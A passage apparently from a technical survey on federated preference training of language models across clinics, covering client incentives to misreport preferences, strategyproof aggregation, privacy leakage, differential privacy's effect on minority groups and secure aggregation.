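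None of the experiments with FedBiscuit, FedRLHF or APPA described above included a corrupted client. Fan and colleagues mention median-based aggregation as an option for FedRLHF, but their algorithm and analysis use the plain average.

### Who gains by misreporting

A clinic that isn't hostile may still send false reports so that its patients get the replies they like. If the server takes the mean of the reports, the two dissenting clinics gain by exaggerating. If each reports −9 instead of −5, the mean falls from 0.6 to −0.2, and the long reply gets the higher score. The other eight can respond in the same way. If the server caps reports at 10 in either direction and every clinic reports the maximum, the mean is 6, which shows only that eight clinics prefer one reply and two prefer the other.

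Clinics that send only choices can misreport them too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count implicit in ordinary reward training gives annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose three clinics rank three replies B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 8 to 7. If the two clinics falsely put B last, A wins by 7 to 6.

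Under the minimum rule, a participant can gain by understating its scores for replies it likes less. In the earlier example of three clinics, reply X scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and reply Y scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so Y had the higher minimum. The first clinic prefers X and can make it win by reporting 0.1 for Y instead of 0.5. The third clinic can then reverse the result by reporting 0 for X.

APPA's weights favour groups with low past scores, so a client can gain influence without changing how it ranks answers. Suppose three clinics each score every answer at about 0.8. The fairness index is 1, and the server weights them equally. If one clinic subtracts 0.2 from all its scores, the index falls to about 0.98, which is below the threshold, and APPA's weights take effect. Once the clinic's past scores reflect the reduction, it has 79% of the weight. A clinic with a harsh automatic scorer would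 get the same advantage by accident.

Other systems also rely on unverified reports from clients. FedMOA gives more influence to clients that report a low accuracy weight, and FedAvg often gives more to clients that report more data.

### Strategyproof training and its price

A training method is strategyproof if no client can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much performance a method loses by being strategyproof. In their model, $k$ people each label $n$ preference pairs, and their rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features. A dishonest person labels the pairs as if they had different weights. The goal is a policy with the highest average reward across the $k$ people, measured by their true weights.

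MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average reward are both provably not strategyproof. With the second method, a single strategic person can, in the worst case, reduce the average reward to almost nothing.

Strict strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the average reward. With $k$ clinics, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or a tenth with ten clinics, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election. By a classic theorem in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. Following one of ten clinics can leave the other nine with no reward, and the two fixed alternatives may be ones that no clinic likes.

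Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm estimates each person's weights, along with a range of plausible values, and takes the median of each weight across people. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with those ranges. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{lost average reward} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

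Here $\kappa_i$ is large if person $i$'s pairs give little information about some of the policies that training could produce. The constant $\kappa^*$ measures the same thing for the best policy only, using the person with the least informative pairs. More pairs per person reduce the incentive to lie. But because the last term has a factor of $k$, if there are ten times as many clients, each must provide a hundred times as many pairs to keep that term constant.

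The guarantees also require that a policy can set the average of each feature independently of the others. This isn't possible for replies to patients, since a reply can't be very short and also explain every step. The first term in the lost reward assumes that the median of the clients' weights approaches their mean as more clients join. That is true when the weights scatter evenly around a centre, but not for the sixty clients at +2 and forty at −5, whose median stays at 2 and mean at −0.8 however many clients join in the same proportions. The results are theoretical, and the algorithm has not yet been tested with real labellers who have something to gain.

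A much better guarantee is possible when someone can check the answers later. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider phone users who answer questions such as whether a road is congested. The platform later compares their reports with data from road sensors and gives more weight to the accurate users. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each user's best strategy. Over $T$ rounds, the total loss from not knowing the most accurate user in advance grows only with $\sqrt T$, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The total loss can grow in proportion to $T$ if the platform instead uses the median or a standard method that infers users' reliability from their reports.

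No later measurement can show whether a patient should have preferred a long reply to a short one. If the server treated the majority's choice as the truth, it would count honest dissenters as inaccurate and give their data less weight. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses the difference in performance between models to filter and weight data from ordinary users. This can help identify careless users, but someone who sincerely prefers a weaker model's plainer answers might also look careless.

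*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that take another approach, paying people for honest subjective answers when nobody can observe the truth. The simplest schemes pay two people when their answers match, so someone who knows their taste is rare has a reason to hide it. Bayesian truth serum avoids this by also asking people to predict others' answers, and paying more for answers that are more common than predicted. Nobody appears to have tried this method with clients in a federated RLHF system.

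A server can at least include some test questions that have a right answer. A clinic that repeatedly prefers a wrong reply, such as the one saying "72 days", probably has a fault, whether its doctors like short or long replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar check on safe prompts, and another that compares updates with those of a few trusted clients. They concede that neither solves the basic problem. A dishonest client can answer the test questions correctly, and the choice of trusted clients determines which preferences look normal.

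### What a client's messages reveal

To check clients, a server needs to see what each one sends, and those messages can reveal the client's preferences. In the one-parameter model of the tablet example, a client's first local step changes the shared score difference $d$ by $\eta(p_k-\sigma(d))$, where $p_k$ is the share of the client's choices that favoured the short reply. The server knows $\eta$ and $d$, so it can work out $p_k$. If $d=0$, $\eta=1$ and the client returns a change of −0.493, the client picked the short reply 0.7% of the time.

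A language model has far too many parameters for such a simple calculation. But if the server generated both answers, a DPO gradient from a single pair still reveals which one the user chose, as a single comparison does in the dueling bandit algorithm.

FedBiscuit's losses and APPA's scores reveal preferences more directly. After receiving thousands of scores, an APPA server could train its own copy of a group's scorer.

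Fan and colleagues write that their experiments show FedRLHF preserves user privacy, but the experiments measured accuracy and reward. They argue that it protects privacy because only model updates leave the client, and they suggest adding differential privacy where users need a formal guarantee. Srewa and colleagues likewise call APPA privacy-preserving because the groups never share their raw preference data. To measure leakage, researchers would have to try to recover clients' choices from their messages and count how often they succeeded. None of the experiments on federated preference training described above did this.

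### Whom differential privacy hurts most

Differential privacy, the kind of limit that Gboard uses, is usually defined by two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if, for any two datasets that differ in only one record, the probability of any outcome on one is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its probability on the other, plus a tiny $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$, and ignoring $\delta$, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 2.7.

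The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO while protecting single records, and leaves user-level protection to future work. Users with many records get much weaker protection. If each preference pair has $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a patient contributes 100 pairs, the patient's guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon=10$, which allows their data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the prompt, the answers and the choice as sensitive. Clinics need this broader protection because hiding only the choice would leave the patient's message exposed.

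One simple way to hide a choice is to flip it at random before recording it. For $\varepsilon=1$, the client flips 27% of its choices. A clinic that picks the short reply 88% of the time then appears to pick it 68% of the time, much as if its software were faulty. The server can correct the estimate using the known flip rate, but the correction magnifies sampling error. With 100 pairs, the error rises from about 3 percentage points to 10. Reducing it to 3 again would take 1,000 pairs.

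Training with private gradients takes two steps. The client shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and then adds random noise to every parameter with standard deviation

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds noise to parameter updates in both RLHF and DPO. To protect whole clients, the system instead clips each client's entire update, as Gboard does.

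Clipping updates and adding noise can both hurt minorities most. Clients far from the shared model tend to send the longest updates, so clipping removes more of theirs. It limits a hostile client in the same way. The noise added to a group's summed updates doesn't shrink when the group is small, so it affects a small group's average more. Suppose the server trains separate reward models for groups of 90 and 10 clients, clips each client's update to length 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each parameter of each group's sum. After averaging, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.11 for the larger group and 1 for the smaller one.

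Jiang and colleagues expect noise to do more damage to DPO than to ordinary fine-tuning, because DPO learns from the difference between two gradients. They conjecture that the number of pairs each client needs grows with $1/(\varepsilon\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the policy separates a client's preferred answers from the others. A client with mild preferences would therefore need the most data.

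Their experiment is too small to test this. They trained 4,096 adapter parameters in a 16-million-parameter model on 120 preference pairs, and accuracy varied irregularly as they increased the noise. By their formula, even at the lowest noise level, the noise vector would typically be about 62 times as long as the longest gradient allowed.

### When the server can see only a sum

Secure aggregation hides each client's message by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose three clinics want to send 2, 1 and −5. Each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. The server might receive 13, 3 and −18. It can't learn any one clinic's message from these figures, but they add up to −2, the correct total.

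The server needs only a sum for FedAvg, so this method works with FedBis and FedRLHF. Jiang and colleagues argue that preference optimisation needs new protocols for its contrastive losses. This seems too strong for plain averaging, because the existing protocol only adds numbers, regardless of which loss produced them.

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the strategyproof algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues all need each client's update separately. A server using secure aggregation therefore can't apply them in their usual form, and it also can't see which client sent −500. FedBiscuit has the same problem because it needs each client's losses separately. Once it has formed the groups, a sum may also cover very few clients. If the server samples five clients from three groups, at least one group has at most one client in that round, and the sum for a single client is that client's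 update.

APPA's published algorithm also requires each group's scores, but part of this conflict comes from how it divides the work. Each group could keep its own history and send $e^{(1-h_g)/T}$ through secure aggregation. The server would return the total, from which each group could calculate its own weight $\alpha_g$. The groups could then send $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$ in the same way, giving the server the sum it needs for the combined reward. The server would no longer see any group's scores, so it couldn't detect whether a group had kept its history artificially low.
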